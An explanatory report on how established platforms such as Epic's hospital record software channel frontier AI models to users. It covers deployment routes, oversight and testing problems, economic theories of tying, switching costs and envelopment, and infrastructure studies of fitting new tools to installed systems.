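# How incumbent software platforms become a main channel for frontier AI models, and what follows for oversight, testing and competition

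## What lies between a frontier model and its user

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train such models, and each offers an app where anyone can ask its models questions. People also use these models through software they already have, such as an office program, phone software or a hospital's patient record system. An incumbent platform is established software of this kind that an organisation depends on and other products must connect to. A nurse who reads a model's answer in the patient record system may not know which company trained the model.

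The arrangement can be seen in unusual detail in US hospitals. Three vendors supply most of the hospitals' record software, federal law regulates that software, and several hospitals have published accounts of how a model works inside it.

### Five layers and four routes

Up to five parties can be involved in producing an answer. The model developer trains the model. A cloud host, such as Microsoft with its Azure service, runs the model on its own computers and accepts requests from customers. A platform vendor builds the features that send those requests; Epic, a Wisconsin company, is the largest in US hospitals. An organisation, here a hospital, buys the platform and decides which features to switch on. The fifth party is the user, who may be a doctor, a nurse or a patient.

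An organisation can delay many of the AI features in the software it uses. In September 2026, Memorial Health in Savannah, Georgia, was holding off on 50 of Epic's AI features and planned to introduce them gradually under clinical oversight (Diaz, *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features*, 2026).

The shortest route from model to user is the developer's own app. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI chooses the model (in July 2026, GPT-5.5 Instant for free accounts and GPT-5.6 Sol for paid ones), and no hospital is involved unless the user connects medical records.

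An organisation can also rent models from a cloud service and build its own tool. Microsoft's *Bridging the gap between AI and medicine* (2026) describes a catalogue of models, including Anthropic's Claude, that health customers can use through a service called Foundry. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* describes InternalGPT, a plain chat window that one academic children's hospital built and connected to models on Azure. Staff generally got new models several months after their public release. The hospital capped each user's monthly use and kept the conversation logs itself, while Azure retained none.

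On the embedded route, the platform vendor uses the model to run a feature of its own software. Epic and smaller firms do this. Elation Health, which sells record software for primary care, moved its chart-insights feature to Claude in November 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26*.

The fourth route is a connected product, a separate AI product that reads from or writes to the platform through an application programming interface (API). An API is a defined way for one program to request data or actions from another. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) announced one such product on 1 September. OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* describes the setup. The hospital's Epic team requests OpenAI's app inside Epic and enables it, first in a test environment with synthetic records. Each clinician then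 signs in with a personal Epic account, and ChatGPT can retrieve only the data that account already has permission to access. The connection is read-only, so ChatGPT cannot place an order or change the chart.

The last two routes are easy to confuse on screen. In some deployments, OpenAI's product appears inside the record software, so the clinician never leaves the patient's chart. But OpenAI still supplies the product, and the hospital can disconnect it without affecting Epic's own features. Epic's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) can also find information and act in other companies' apps through Connectors, which Epic launched in October 2026 (Landi, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*, 2026).

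### The electronic health record and its vendors

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software a hospital uses to keep patient records, orders, notes, messages and bills. Clinicians spend much of the working day using it. Patients see part of it through a portal, where they can read test results and write to their care team. Primary care physicians typically spend an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages, according to *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*.

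Public money built much of this market. The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act of 2009 offered hospitals and doctors payments for adopting electronic records. The same article puts the subsidies at more than $34 billion. The act also encouraged messaging between patients and clinicians, and nearly 90% of US health systems now have a patient portal, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*.

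Replacing a hospital's EHR is slow and expensive. The hospital has to move its records, retrain its staff and rebuild the links to laboratory and billing systems while still treating patients. Economists call what a customer loses by changing supplier a switching cost. KLAS Research, which tracks health software through conversations with its buyers, writes in *Uncertainty on Multiple Fronts Slowed EHR Purchases* that the decision to replace an EHR is often years in the making. It counted 60 organisations that made such a decision in 2025, representing 164 hospitals, down from 272 the year before. Some of them only moved to a newer product from the same vendor.

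As a result, three vendors supplied about four-fifths of US acute-care hospitals in 2025, according to the KLAS data in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems*. Epic had 43.7%, Oracle Health 21.9% and MEDITECH 14.7%. Epic's share of hospital beds was higher, at 56.9%, because its customers tend to be larger. Oracle entered the market in 2022 by buying Cerner for $28.3 billion and has lost share since. Among the Oracle customers KLAS sampled, 30% said the product was not in their long-term plans, and another 35% said they might leave or "want to leave but can't".

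KLAS calls its figures directionally correct. Oracle Health declined for the second year in a row to supply a list of new contracts, so KLAS may have missed some of Oracle's smaller ones. A few missing contracts would not close a gap of more than twenty percentage points. But the shares measure contracts for record software, and a hospital that runs Epic may get its AI from another supplier.

### One message through the embedded route

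Epic's first uses of a large language model included drafting replies to patients. Epic announced the feature with Microsoft, and the first customers began using it in April 2023, according to McGunigal (2025), *Healthcare Intelligence*. Two early users published detailed descriptions: UW Health in Wisconsin, in Afshar, Gao and colleagues (2024), *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers*, and Stanford, in Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*.

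The process begins when a patient writes to the clinic through MyChart, Epic's portal. At Stanford the message went to Epic, where one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, sorted it into one of four classes that Epic had defined in advance: general questions, test results, medications or paperwork. Epic chose that model to save money and computing power. Messages got no draft reply if they were in a language other than English, had attachments, or were sent by someone else on the patient's behalf.

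The class determined the prompt, the text that the software sends to the model. Part of the prompt is instructions, which UW Health's own informatics staff wrote and tried out in Epic's testing environment. They could supply only one prompt at system level, so dermatologists and psychiatrists shared it. The rest of the prompt is data. The software used commands in Epic's templates to pull the patient's name, age, allergies, medications and most recent clinical note from the chart.

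The software then sent a request to GPT-4. Epic had fixed the model's settings, and UW Health could not change them. They included the temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of words) and a limit of 500 tokens, or word fragments, on the reply. Afshar and colleagues report that patient data stayed within Epic's secure environment and that OpenAI neither stored it nor trained on it.

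Finally, the clinician saw the patient's message beside the draft and could start from the draft or from a blank reply. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* gives the example of a patient whose knee had improved but whose elbow hurt. The model drafted 103 words that raised a possible x-ray or physical therapy, and the physician sent 59. The draft ended with a line disclosing that software had generated part of the message. UW Health instead told patients in general terms that AI might help with drafts, and did not label individual messages.

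OpenAI trained both models but made none of the choices along this path. Those choices also keep changing. Emory Healthcare in Georgia started with GPT-3.5 in 2024 and was using GPT-5.1 by April 2026, according to Snider's *Less Typing and Forwarding, More Caring* (2026). In May 2025, Emory replaced its long prompts with short pieces of text, each tied to one or more of 16 message categories. If a patient asks about changing a dose after a blood test, the software now combines the pieces for medications with those for results.

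The drafts changed with each new model. With GPT-5.1 they grew wordier, invited further discussion more often, and tended to anticipate worsening symptoms and add guidance for that case. The remedy was another instruction to leave out precautionary advice about urgent or emergency care unless explicitly instructed to include it. There is a reasonable case for this, since Emory's policy is to telephone patients whose messages mention symptoms that need investigation. But a sentence of local text removed a cautious tendency of the model, and OpenAI's own testing of GPT-5.1 is unlikely to have covered that sentence. Snider does not say whether Epic or Emory decided on the upgrades.

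Other embedded features have allowed fewer local changes. The chart-summary tool that UC San Diego Health set up with Epic ran on the original March 2023 version of GPT-4 with a single fixed prompt, according to *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*.

### Which models the platforms run on

Epic now sells its AI as Art for clinicians, Emmie for patients and Penny for billing. In August 2026, hospitals could choose from 120 AI features and, in an early programme, build their own agents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026).

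Epic discloses little about the models its software uses. In February 2026 a spokesperson told Fierce Healthcare, for *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*, that the company uses "a variety of different models through the Microsoft Azure platform", but named none. Epic's public page *Artificial Intelligence* gives a single example, GPT-4, which is more than three years old, and only customers with a login can see the detailed documentation. An outsider learns more from a talk by an Emory manager than from Epic's website. Epic is also training its own models. Its Curiosity model is trained on patient records to forecast events such as readmission to hospital, and Epic plans to build it into the record software in March 2027. Anthropic's *Q&A with Seth Hain, SVP of R&D at Epic* describes Epic's staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but that is not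 evidence that Claude runs in the product hospitals buy.

Microsoft is both a cloud host and a platform vendor. It lets Foundry customers pick a model by name, and it also offers Copilot, the assistant in its office software. Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Transformation Brief* (2026) reports that in late July Microsoft "doubled down on multi-model AI" while building a single Copilot app. An office worker therefore can't tell from the Copilot name which model wrote a given paragraph.

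### What the extra layers put in question

Oversight is the most immediate problem. If an embedded model starts giving bad advice, someone has to notice, and someone has to be able to limit or withdraw the model. When a hospital uses the model, the developer knows it best but may never see the patient's chart or the prompt. The hospital sees both but doesn't control the model.

Outsiders also have more difficulty testing a model inside another company's software. A researcher can test ChatGPT by opening an account and asking questions. Testing Epic's draft replies as patients receive them requires a hospital's permission, its instructions to the model and realistic records, and the results may not hold at another hospital.

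In February 2026 Epic released its own AI scribe, which listens to a patient's visit and drafts the note. This put it in competition with independent vendors such as Abridge and Ambience, which already sold scribes to hospitals. In hospitals that use Epic, these vendors' products have to fit into a record system that their competitor controls.

All of this matters less if model developers reach people directly and incumbents become a less important channel. There is some evidence for this shift. Epic announced Emmie in August 2025, but OpenAI was the first to let patients ask questions about their own records, as MedCity News (2026) pointed out in January, and Anthropic followed soon after. Epic's executives take the threat seriously. At the company's August 2026 meeting, Carl Dvorak, president of Epic International, urged hospitals to move faster before patients stopped trusting them as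 their primary source of medical information.

The head start was short, however. Sutter Health switched on Emmie's conversational assistant in March 2026, four months before OpenAI began opening its health features to US users beyond a limited early group. The medical records that ChatGPT reads still come from hospital systems. In OpenAI's early testing, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside the separate health section it had built, so the company let people use their records anywhere in ChatGPT. This finding helps both sides of the argument, because people seem to ask wherever they already are. A patient at home may well be using ChatGPT, while a nurse with a chart open is more likely to be using Epic.

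## Economic models of why incumbents gain the distribution of AI

A hospital that wants software to draft its visit notes can switch on the tool its record vendor supplies, or buy one from an independent vendor, a company that does not own the record system. Suppose it picks whichever leaves it better off. The independent tool wins only if

v1 − p1 − c > v2 − p2

Here v1 is what the independent tool is worth to the hospital in a year and p1 is its price, while v2 and p2 are the corresponding value and price for the platform's tool. The last term, c, is the extra cost of procuring an outside tool and integrating it with the record, compared with setting up the platform's own tool.

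As an invented example, suppose both tools cost $80,000 a year, and the independent tool is worth $200,000 a year to the hospital while the platform's tool is worth $150,000. If c is $60,000, the hospital's net benefit is $60,000 from the independent tool and $70,000 from the platform's, so it is right to choose the platform's tool even though that tool is worse. If c falls to $20,000, the net benefit of the independent tool rises to $100,000 and the hospital chooses it instead.

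At equal prices, the hospital is indifferent between the tools when c is 50, the difference in their value. If c is 60, the independent vendor can still win by charging less than 70, but the platform can cut its price too. If the platform adds its tool to the record system at no extra charge, the hospital gets 150 from it. The independent vendor can't match that even by giving its tool away, because the hospital would get only 200 − 60 = 140.

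### The two parts of c

Part of c is the work needed to match the tool's data fields to the record's, check its security, negotiate a contract and train the staff. The platform sets the rest by deciding what to charge for access, how long approval takes, which data an API exposes, whether an outside tool can write to the chart, and how many clicks away from the chart the tool appears.

Suppose that 25 of the 60 is engineering, that the platform sets the other 35, and that each tool costs its maker 40 to run. After real costs, the independent tool creates 135 of value (200 − 40 − 25) and the platform's tool creates 110. The hospital still chooses the platform's tool, so 25 of value is lost. If all 60 is engineering, the independent tool creates only 100, and the platform's tool is the best choice for everybody. An observer who sees only what the hospital bought can't tell which case applies.

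The parts are also hard to separate. A platform that takes four months to review an outside tool may be protecting patients' data, its own sales, or both.

Frontier models probably make c more decisive, because competitors can rent the same model. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models a developer that sells one model to two competing firms, as when two makers of legal assistants both fine-tune OpenAI's GPT by training it further on their own data. The first firm's product has quality α + V1 and the second's has quality α + V2, where α is the base quality of the shared model and V1 and V2 are what each firm's own data adds. The difference in quality is V1 − V2, so a better frontier model improves both products without changing the gap between them. This result depends on the assumption that the two terms simply add, and in practice a skilled independent vendor might get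 more out of a better model than a record vendor does. But if the shared model doesn't create a difference between v1 and v2, the tools compete on data, design and c, and the record vendor starts with an advantage in at least c.

### Lock-in and shopping costs

Hospitals are slow to replace their record systems, as the previous section described. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) surveys how such switching costs affect competition. These costs arise when a buyer makes a series of purchases that have to work together, including follow-on products such as service and repair. An AI tool is a follow-on product for a hospital that already has a record system.

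Contracts tend to cover only the present, so sellers compete hard for the first sale and recover the early discount by overcharging later. Farrell and Klemperer call this "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing. In the simplest models it does no harm, because the discount makes up for the overcharge. They doubt that the two usually balance, and on balance expect switching costs to raise prices. Hospital AI gives some reason to share their doubt, since a hospital that signed for a record system in 2012 could hardly have bargained for a discount to offset the future price of AI drafts.

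Most of c is a shopping cost, the cost of using different suppliers for different goods at the same time. A hospital incurs it by adding a second supplier, even if it has no plans to leave its record vendor. Shopping costs make it hard for single-product firms to enter a market, and they encourage established firms to offer a full line, perhaps with too many products. Epic's 120 AI features look like such a line, though the count alone can't show whether there are too many.

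Switching costs sometimes help entrants. A firm that must charge old and new customers the same price is tempted to keep it high for its locked-in customers, which leaves new customers to smaller rivals. Hospitals rarely replace whole record systems, so few new customers exist in that market. Until recently, almost every hospital was a new customer for AI tools, so the effect could matter more there.

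### Why a monopolist might gain nothing by tying

Tying means selling one product only together with another, or on terms that make taking both the only sensible choice. One concern is that a company with a monopoly in record systems would use tying to gain a second monopoly in AI tools. Economists and lawyers in the Chicago tradition argued that it would gain nothing by doing so.

Whinston (1989), in *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion*, quotes an example from the legal scholar Richard Posner. A customer will pay up to $1 for a computation that takes one second of machine time and ten punch cards. Cards cost a cent each on the open market, so the computer's owner can charge 90 cents for the machine time. If the owner requires the customer to buy the cards from it at ten cents each, the cards cost $1 and the owner can't charge anything for the machine time. The customer pays $1 either way,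 and the owner makes no more profit.

The same reasoning applies to the hospital. Suppose that the record system is indispensable, that its vendor can charge whatever the system is worth, and that the vendor adds nothing of its own to c. If only the platform's tool is available, the record vendor can collect the 110 of value that the tool creates. If an independent vendor sells the better tool at its running cost, that tool creates 135 of value, and the record vendor can raise the price of the record system by 135, so it would lose 25 by keeping the better tool out.

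Whinston proved that the argument holds even when the rival has market power. The monopolist could sell the record and the tool separately, pricing its tool just below cost and setting the record's price so that the two add up to the best price it could get for a bundle. If no rival enters, it earns what it would have earned from the bundle. If a rival wins some customers, they still pay the high price for the record, and the monopolist avoids selling them its tool at a loss.

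### When tying pays

That proof requires the record to be essential for every use of the tool, which is doubtful for hospitals. Whinston shows that tying can be profitable if customers have an inferior substitute for the monopolist's main product, because the substitute limits what the monopolist can charge for that product. Hospitals can buy record software from Oracle Health or MEDITECH, so Epic can't raise the price of its own by the full value of another company's better scribe. The scribe's maker keeps some of that value, and Epic might earn more if the scribe disappeared.

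Tying can also be profitable if some of the tool's buyers don't need the monopolist's product. Whinston's example is spare parts for people who already own the machine. For a scribe, these buyers are clinics that run other record software. A platform that drove the scribe's maker out of business could take over those sales as well.

A platform could drive an independent vendor out of business only if the vendor's business has economies of scale. Suppose the vendor has fixed costs of $24 million a year and earns $40,000 a year from each hospital after running costs, so it needs 600 hospitals to break even. In an open market it would win 1,000. If it loses all those on a platform with Epic's 43.7% share of hospitals, it has 563 left and closes, and the hospitals on other platforms lose the tool too. Economists call this foreclosure, conduct that denies rivals the customers or inputs they need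 to compete.

In Whinston's basic model, where all customers value the main product equally, the monopolist must also commit to the tie. Once it can sell only the bundle, it earns nothing on the record unless it also sells the tool, so it prices the bundle aggressively and the rival's profits fall. A company can commit through product design, for example by building interfaces that don't fit a rival's parts, but not through a price list, which it can change quickly. An AI feature that shares code and screens with the chart is closer to design, while a discount on a package of features is closer to a price list.

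Whinston did not conclude that the law should ban tying. When a rival leaves, customers lose variety and often pay more for everything, but the industry saves the rival's fixed costs, so the total effect can be positive or negative. He thought a practical legal standard would be extremely difficult to write.

A monopolist may also tie its products to secure later profits from upgrades. In *Tying, Upgrades, and Switching Costs in Durable-Goods Markets*, Carlton and Waldman (2005) use a two-period model in which customers buy a durable main product, such as an operating system, and a durable add-on. In the second period, they can buy an upgrade to the add-on. If a rival sells them a better add-on in the first period, it also sells them the upgrade, and the monopolist earns nothing more because it has already sold its main product. A monopolist that expects large profits from upgrades may therefore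 tie from the start, even if its main product is essential.

Leasing removes this motive because a monopolist that leases can set a new price for the main product in the second period. But if customers also prefer to stay with the add-on they know, tying may be profitable even with leasing. Hospital AI has both features, since models improve quickly and a hospital that has written its own prompt text, as Emory did, would have to redo some of that work if it switched suppliers.

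In the model, customers can't undo the tie. If a hospital can still add an outside tool, Carlton and Waldman find that tying is no different from giving the platform's tool away. An independent vendor can still lose in that case, as the vendor in the example above lost to a free tool.

### An agent that could replace the record's screens

A monopolist may also tie to defend the product it already has. *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power* (Carlton and Waldman, 2002) models a company whose monopoly is safe now but could be challenged later. A rival makes a better complement, a product that people use together with the main one. If the complement succeeds, the rival has a reason to make its own version of the main product, because it could keep more of the value its complement creates. By tying now, the monopolist prevents the rival from getting established in the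 complement, which gives the rival less reason to compete with the main product later. The paper's example is Microsoft's decision to build Internet Explorer into Windows, at a time when a successful rival browser might have grown into a substitute for Windows.

An AI agent could play the browser's role in a hospital. At first it would depend on the record system, reading charts through its API while clinicians still entered orders on its screens. If clinicians liked the agent, they would start asking it for summaries instead of opening charts, and then let it prepare orders. After a few years, new staff would learn to use the agent but learn little about the record system. Retraining staff is a large part of what makes a record system hard to replace. If staff worked through an agent, a hospital could change the underlying database and most of them would notice little. The record vendor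 would still store the data and run the billing, but customers would have less reason to stay.

A vendor that expected an agent to eventually replace its record system would want to keep the agent weak, even though a good agent makes that system more valuable today. This motive doesn't apply to every AI tool. Software that suggests billing codes, for example, has no obvious way to replace the record system. Carlton and Waldman note the same limit in Microsoft's case, since few of the programs it bundled could ever have replaced Windows.

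It's hard to tell from outside whether a platform is limiting an AI model to protect itself from competition or out of caution. ChatGPT's connection to Epic can read a chart but can't place an order. Placing orders is roughly where a substitute for Epic's screens would have to begin, but it's also where a model's error could lead to a wrong prescription. A vendor with no fear of rivals might well set the same limit for safety, and OpenAI may have wanted it as much as Epic did.

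The defence would also work better against some agents than others. In the 2002 theory, the monopolist succeeds by making it unprofitable for the rival to enter the complementary market. A small company whose only product is a clinical agent could go out of business if it lost Epic's hospitals as customers. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users elsewhere, so a record vendor can't put it out of business this way, although it could still make hospitals an unattractive market for it.

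*Tying in Evolving Industries, When Future Entry Cannot be Deterred* (Fumagalli and Motta, 2019) shows that tying can be profitable even when the monopolist knows it can't keep a rival out in the end. The monopolist gives up some profit now to become the only supplier of the complement. When a rival later offers a better version of the main product, buyers still need the complement, so the monopolist can take part of the rival's gains through the complement's price. For a vendor of hospital record systems, the complement might be the AI scribe. If only that vendor's scribe has survived, a hospital that moves to a rival's record system still needs that scribe.

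The strategy weakens if one entrant makes both products, or if many customers use several suppliers at once, as a physician does by keeping ChatGPT open beside Epic.

### Envelopment by a neighbouring platform

*Platform Envelopment* (Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne, 2007) treats Microsoft's bundling as a way for one platform to enter another's market. The attacker adds the target's function to its own product and sells the two together to customers they already share. It doesn't need a better product. In 1998 RealNetworks had more than 90% of the market for streaming media software. Microsoft put its own media player into Windows, and the matching server software into Windows NT, at no extra cost. The player offered no major improvement over RealNetworks' player, but RealNetworks still lost share rapidly.

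In the model, a buyer compares a product's value with its price plus the cost of switching to it, much as the hospital does above. In the simplest case, buyers vary in how much they value each of the two products. If the attacker sells only the bundle, the target keeps just the buyers who care a lot about its product and little about the attacker's. That is half as many as it would keep if the attacker had offered a rival product on its own. In a hospital that runs Epic, almost nobody cares a lot about a scribe and little about the chart, since everyone who would use a scribe needs the chart.

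For complements, Eisenmann and colleagues expect envelopment to succeed when the two products have largely the same users. They collected 42 examples of envelopment attacks and judged that by 2010 the attacker had largely or fully displaced the target in four, including the attacks on Real and Netscape. In 30, the attacker entered the market but the target held its position, so the usual outcome was two competitors. The other eight attacks had failed or were going badly, including Google Buzz's attack on Twitter. They did not assemble the list as a sample for testing hypotheses, and some of the verdicts would look different today.

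The strong form of the theory also assumes that customers can't buy the attacker's main product alone. But hospitals can decline Epic's AI features, as Memorial Health did with 50 of them, at least for a time. A hospital that prefers an outside scribe can ignore Epic's, unless the price of Epic's record system already includes it.

AI developers could also envelop incumbents. If clinicians already use a developer's AI assistant at home, the developer could add functions that the record system now provides. This threat may help explain Epic's Connectors, which let Epic's agents work in other companies' apps.

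### Who keeps the profit from a good model

The CAT scanner shows how an inventor can lose to companies that already know the customers. The British company EMI invented the scanner, which builds cross-sectional images of the body from x-rays, and one of its engineers shared a Nobel Prize for the work. EMI introduced the scanner in the United States in 1973, lost the lead within six years, and had left the business by the eighth year.

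In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 article, Teece attributes EMI's failure in the scanner business to its inability to provide training and servicing. Buyers needed both because the scanner was more sophisticated than most hospital equipment. General Electric and Technicare already sold and supported medical equipment, and they could copy the essentials of the scanner once it was on the market.

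Teece uses the term "complementary assets" for what is needed to sell an invention, such as distribution and servicing. Who profits from an invention depends on how easily others can imitate it and on who controls these assets. If imitation is easy and one firm controls a specialised asset, that firm can take most of the profit, and in an extreme case all of it. If the invention is hard to copy and many partners could bring it to market, the inventor has the stronger bargaining position.

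For an embedded model, the developer is the inventor and the platform owns the distribution. If a platform's drafting feature is worth 150 to a hospital with the best alternative model and 155 with one developer's model, that developer can charge the platform at most 5 more than its competitors charge. If its model raises the feature's value to 190, it can charge up to 40 more. The platform is therefore in a stronger position when models are interchangeable than when one developer's model is clearly better.

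The developer's share of the 40 depends on what each side would do without the other. The platform could use the alternative model, and the developer could sell its own connected product to the hospital, where c again applies. Suppose this product is also worth 190, and the platform's feature on the alternative model still leaves the hospital with 70. With c at 60, the developer can charge at most 60 (190 − 60 − 70), which leaves it 20 after running costs of 40. With c at 25, it can charge 95 and keep 55. A platform that raises c therefore makes its own tool more attractive and also weakens the developer's position in negotiating over the embedded model.

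Platforms have an interest in keeping models interchangeable. Epic says it uses a variety of models, and Microsoft has promoted the choice of several in Copilot. But the models aren't perfectly interchangeable. Emory had to adjust its instructions after moving to GPT-5.1, which suggests that each change of model takes some work.

Independent vendors face a risk that Teece also describes: a partner with a unique asset may learn to make the innovator's product itself and become a better-placed competitor. Scribe vendors that had adapted their products to Epic were in that position when Epic released its own scribe. Epic already had the customers and the screens they used, whether or not it had learned anything from the vendors.

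Recent work on AI points out that the developer may be the one with the unique asset. The essay *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) examines inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. If only a few companies can run frontier models reliably, products built on those models depend on those companies. The essay argues that foreclosure, if it occurs, will often work through worse terms of access and steering users, not only through posted prices. It also describes an "open early / closed late" pattern, in which a supplier gives generous access until customers depend on it and then tightens the terms.

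A companion paper, also called *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), formalizes this argument and derives the conditions under which such conduct is profitable. Its model has a single dominant supplier, but three major suppliers were selling to businesses in April 2026. A platform with three suppliers can threaten to leave any of them, so the conclusions apply only where one AI model is well ahead for the task. The same reasoning applies more readily to record vendors, which can also worsen the terms of access through slow approval and incomplete data, because a hospital can't change its record system as fast as a platform can change its AI model.

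### The case for a single supplier

Much of what a hospital saves by buying AI from its existing software platform is real. It signs one contract, runs one security review, trains staff on one set of screens and sends patient data to fewer companies. A single supplier can also fix a fault without arguing with another over who is responsible. Teece argues more generally that common ownership aligns incentives where contracts between separate companies are hard to write and enforce.

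Integration can also improve the product. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) compares a developer that licenses its model to a separate firm, which adapts and deploys it, with a single company that does everything itself. The licence fee reduces what the separate firm gains from adapting the model, so it puts in less effort. The single company pays no such fee, so it adapts the model more, and it carries that experience into the next period.

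The drawback is that, in the paper's main case, the integrated company has to keep using its own model, while a separate firm can switch if a newcomer offers one that is easier to adapt. Which arrangement is better depends on how fast better models arrive and how much of the accumulated experience is useful only with the old model. Epic's own forecasting model, Curiosity, looks like a case for integration, since its value lies in how well it fits patient records. The freedom to switch is probably worth more for drafting letters to patients, which is closer to what every general-purpose model can do.

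Carlton and Waldman, economists who showed how tying can do harm, have also warned against assuming that it does. In *How Economics Can Improve Antitrust Doctrine towards Tie-In Sales*, they recommend using theory to rule out many cases from the start, including those where the main product faces competition, and taking a highly conservative approach to the rest. A complaint about Epic's AI tools might therefore be ruled out early, since Epic has competitors in electronic health record software.

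But in one of Whinston's exceptions, an inferior competitor is what makes tying profitable. Whether tying is profitable for Epic then depends on how much competition restrains it, which market share doesn't measure. A hospital that would need years to move to Oracle Health may be paying Epic as much as it would if it had no alternative.

### The size of c

None of this work measures c for a hospital. The theories show the direction of c's effect and what a platform might gain by raising it, but not whether a real hospital's c is 20 or 60, and in the opening example the outcome changes at 50. c also varies by user. For a person with a phone, it may be the minute it takes to install an app, so the choice depends on the tool's value, and developers can reach people directly. It is a little higher for an office worker who can paste a document into a chat window, and highest for a hospital that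 wants an outside tool to read and write its records, though federal rules on access to health data may be lowering c for hospitals.

The split of c between engineering and the platform's own terms is even harder to observe. Platforms know what they charge and how long they take, and hospitals know how many hours their staff spent, but neither has much reason to publish this. Market shares don't reveal the split either, because a high c leads to the same purchases whichever source it comes from.

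Researchers could compare platforms by studying an independent vendor that connects the same AI scribe to Epic, Oracle Health and MEDITECH. The vendor's work should be similar each time, so large differences in fees, waiting time or missing data would come mostly from the platforms, though some would reflect the age and design of the platforms' software.

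## Case studies of how new technology is fitted to installed systems

The economic models represent all the work of connecting a new tool to an old system as a single cost, c. Researchers in infrastructure studies examine that work directly, following real systems for years through observation, interviews and archives. They pay most attention to the installed base, meaning the existing systems, data, habits and contracts that anything new has to fit.

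### A system that biologists liked but rarely used

*Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (Star and Ruhleder, 1996) examines the Worm Community System, software for about 1,400 biologists who studied a nematode worm. The system combined a genetic map, research notes, a directory of scientists and the field's newsletter. Over three years, Star and Ruhleder visited 25 laboratories and more than 100 biologists. Although most of the biologists said they liked the system, most never signed on.

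Laboratories had trouble with the computing setup needed to run the software. It ran on Unix, an operating system that few biologists knew, and one student described a colleague who had needed three months to print something. In one laboratory the program was on a machine that belonged to plant geneticists upstairs, so the worm biologists could use it only in the evenings and at weekends. Money or training could solve some of these problems, but others arose from a combination of circumstances. For example, a laboratory might buy the right workstation and then find that the campus computer centre didn't want to service it.

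In the economic model, all of this would count as a high c, which a vendor could offset by lowering the price. The biologists' experience suggests that money accounts for only part of it, since one of the poorest laboratories actively used the system on outdated computers.

An installed system can keep a new one out and still lose users to a third. Many of the biologists who did not adopt the new system turned to Gopher and Mosaic, early internet tools that did less but were easier to set up. Similarly, a doctor may open ChatGPT instead of waiting for the hospital to connect an AI tool.

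### What the properties of infrastructure imply for an embedded model

Star and Ruhleder define infrastructure by how people relate to it. The water supply is part of making dinner for a cook, but something to repair for a plumber. Similarly, Epic is infrastructure to a nurse and a daily task to the analysts who maintain it. Four of the eight properties of infrastructure they list matter most for a model inside record software.

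New infrastructure is built on an installed base and inherits its strengths and limits. Optical fibre, for example, runs along old railway lines. A model that drafts replies from a patient's chart is therefore likely to repeat the chart's errors, such as a mistake in the latest clinical note. A better model might notice a contradiction in the chart, but it can't supply a test result that nobody entered.

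Infrastructure is also embedded in other social and technical arrangements. Suppose a hospital clinic gets used to AI drafts and assigns fewer nurses to its inbox. The hospital could still switch the feature off in minutes, but messages would pile up until it found more staff. To keep the option of withdrawing a model, a hospital has to plan who would take over the work as well as how to switch off the software.

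People learn to use infrastructure as they become members of a group, and it seems strange to them until then. *Shoulder-to-shoulder*, a study of municipal health staff in Norway, cites Nordic research in which formal training on record systems did not address the practical tasks of clinical work. If the same holds for AI, staff will learn from colleagues when to trust an AI draft, and a vendor's guidance will influence them less than their colleagues' habits.

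Health systems also employ many people with these skills. *Integrating Option Grid Patient Decision Aids in the Epic Electronic Health Record* describes an attempt to connect one outside tool to Epic at five US health systems, four of which had an estimated 150 to 300 Epic software analysts each. A hospital that wants an outside AI tool will probably ask analysts like these to connect it, and they know Epic's own features best.

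Finally, people notice infrastructure when it breaks. Jørgenrud (2026) reported in *Epic stanser utvikling etter KI-funn* that Epic paused development work in October 2026 after AI uncovered vulnerabilities that could threaten patient data. The report appeared in Norway, where a whole region's hospitals run on Epic. But an AI model can fail without anything breaking, as when a draft with a wrong dose arrives on time and looks like any other draft. Staff who notice the model only when it stops working will miss such errors, so someone has to look for them on purpose.

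### Starting a system, keeping it adaptable and joining it to others

A new system that depends on wide use is worth little to its first users. Hanseth and Lyytinen (2010), in *Design Theory for Dynamic Complexity in Information Infrastructures*, call this the bootstrap problem. They advise starting with something simple that meets early users' needs directly. Designers also can't know how large the system will become or what people will want from it, which Hanseth and Lyytinen call the adaptability problem. For this they recommend modular designs that others can build on, and they illustrate both recommendations with the history of the internet. In an earlier paper that also covers Norwegian health care, they add that designers should use the installed base while avoiding technological lock-in.

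Embedded AI features easily solve the bootstrap problem, which is that a new technology must be useful before many people have adopted it. A draft reply helps a doctor even if no other doctor uses the feature, and the platform vendor has already connected the feature to the patient's chart. Adaptability is less certain, because the vendor's templates and message categories make the feature useful on the first day but also tie it to that vendor's software.

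A gateway is a device or program that joins systems that weren't designed to work together. A travel adapter, for example, lets a British plug draw power from a French socket without either country changing its standard. In health care, *Comparing International Experiences With Electronic Health Records Among Emergency Medicine Physicians* describes Norway's national Core Journal, launched in 2012. The journal gives physicians critical information about a patient wherever earlier treatment took place, although hospitals and clinics keep separate records. ChatGPT's read-only connection to Epic is also a gateway.

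Gateways make it easier to add a new system, which also helps the old system stay in use. A hospital that can attach a good outside tool to its record software has less reason to replace that software. Gateways also carry only what their designers include. The Core Journal, for example, holds information that doctors need to prevent serious harm, which is much less than a full record.

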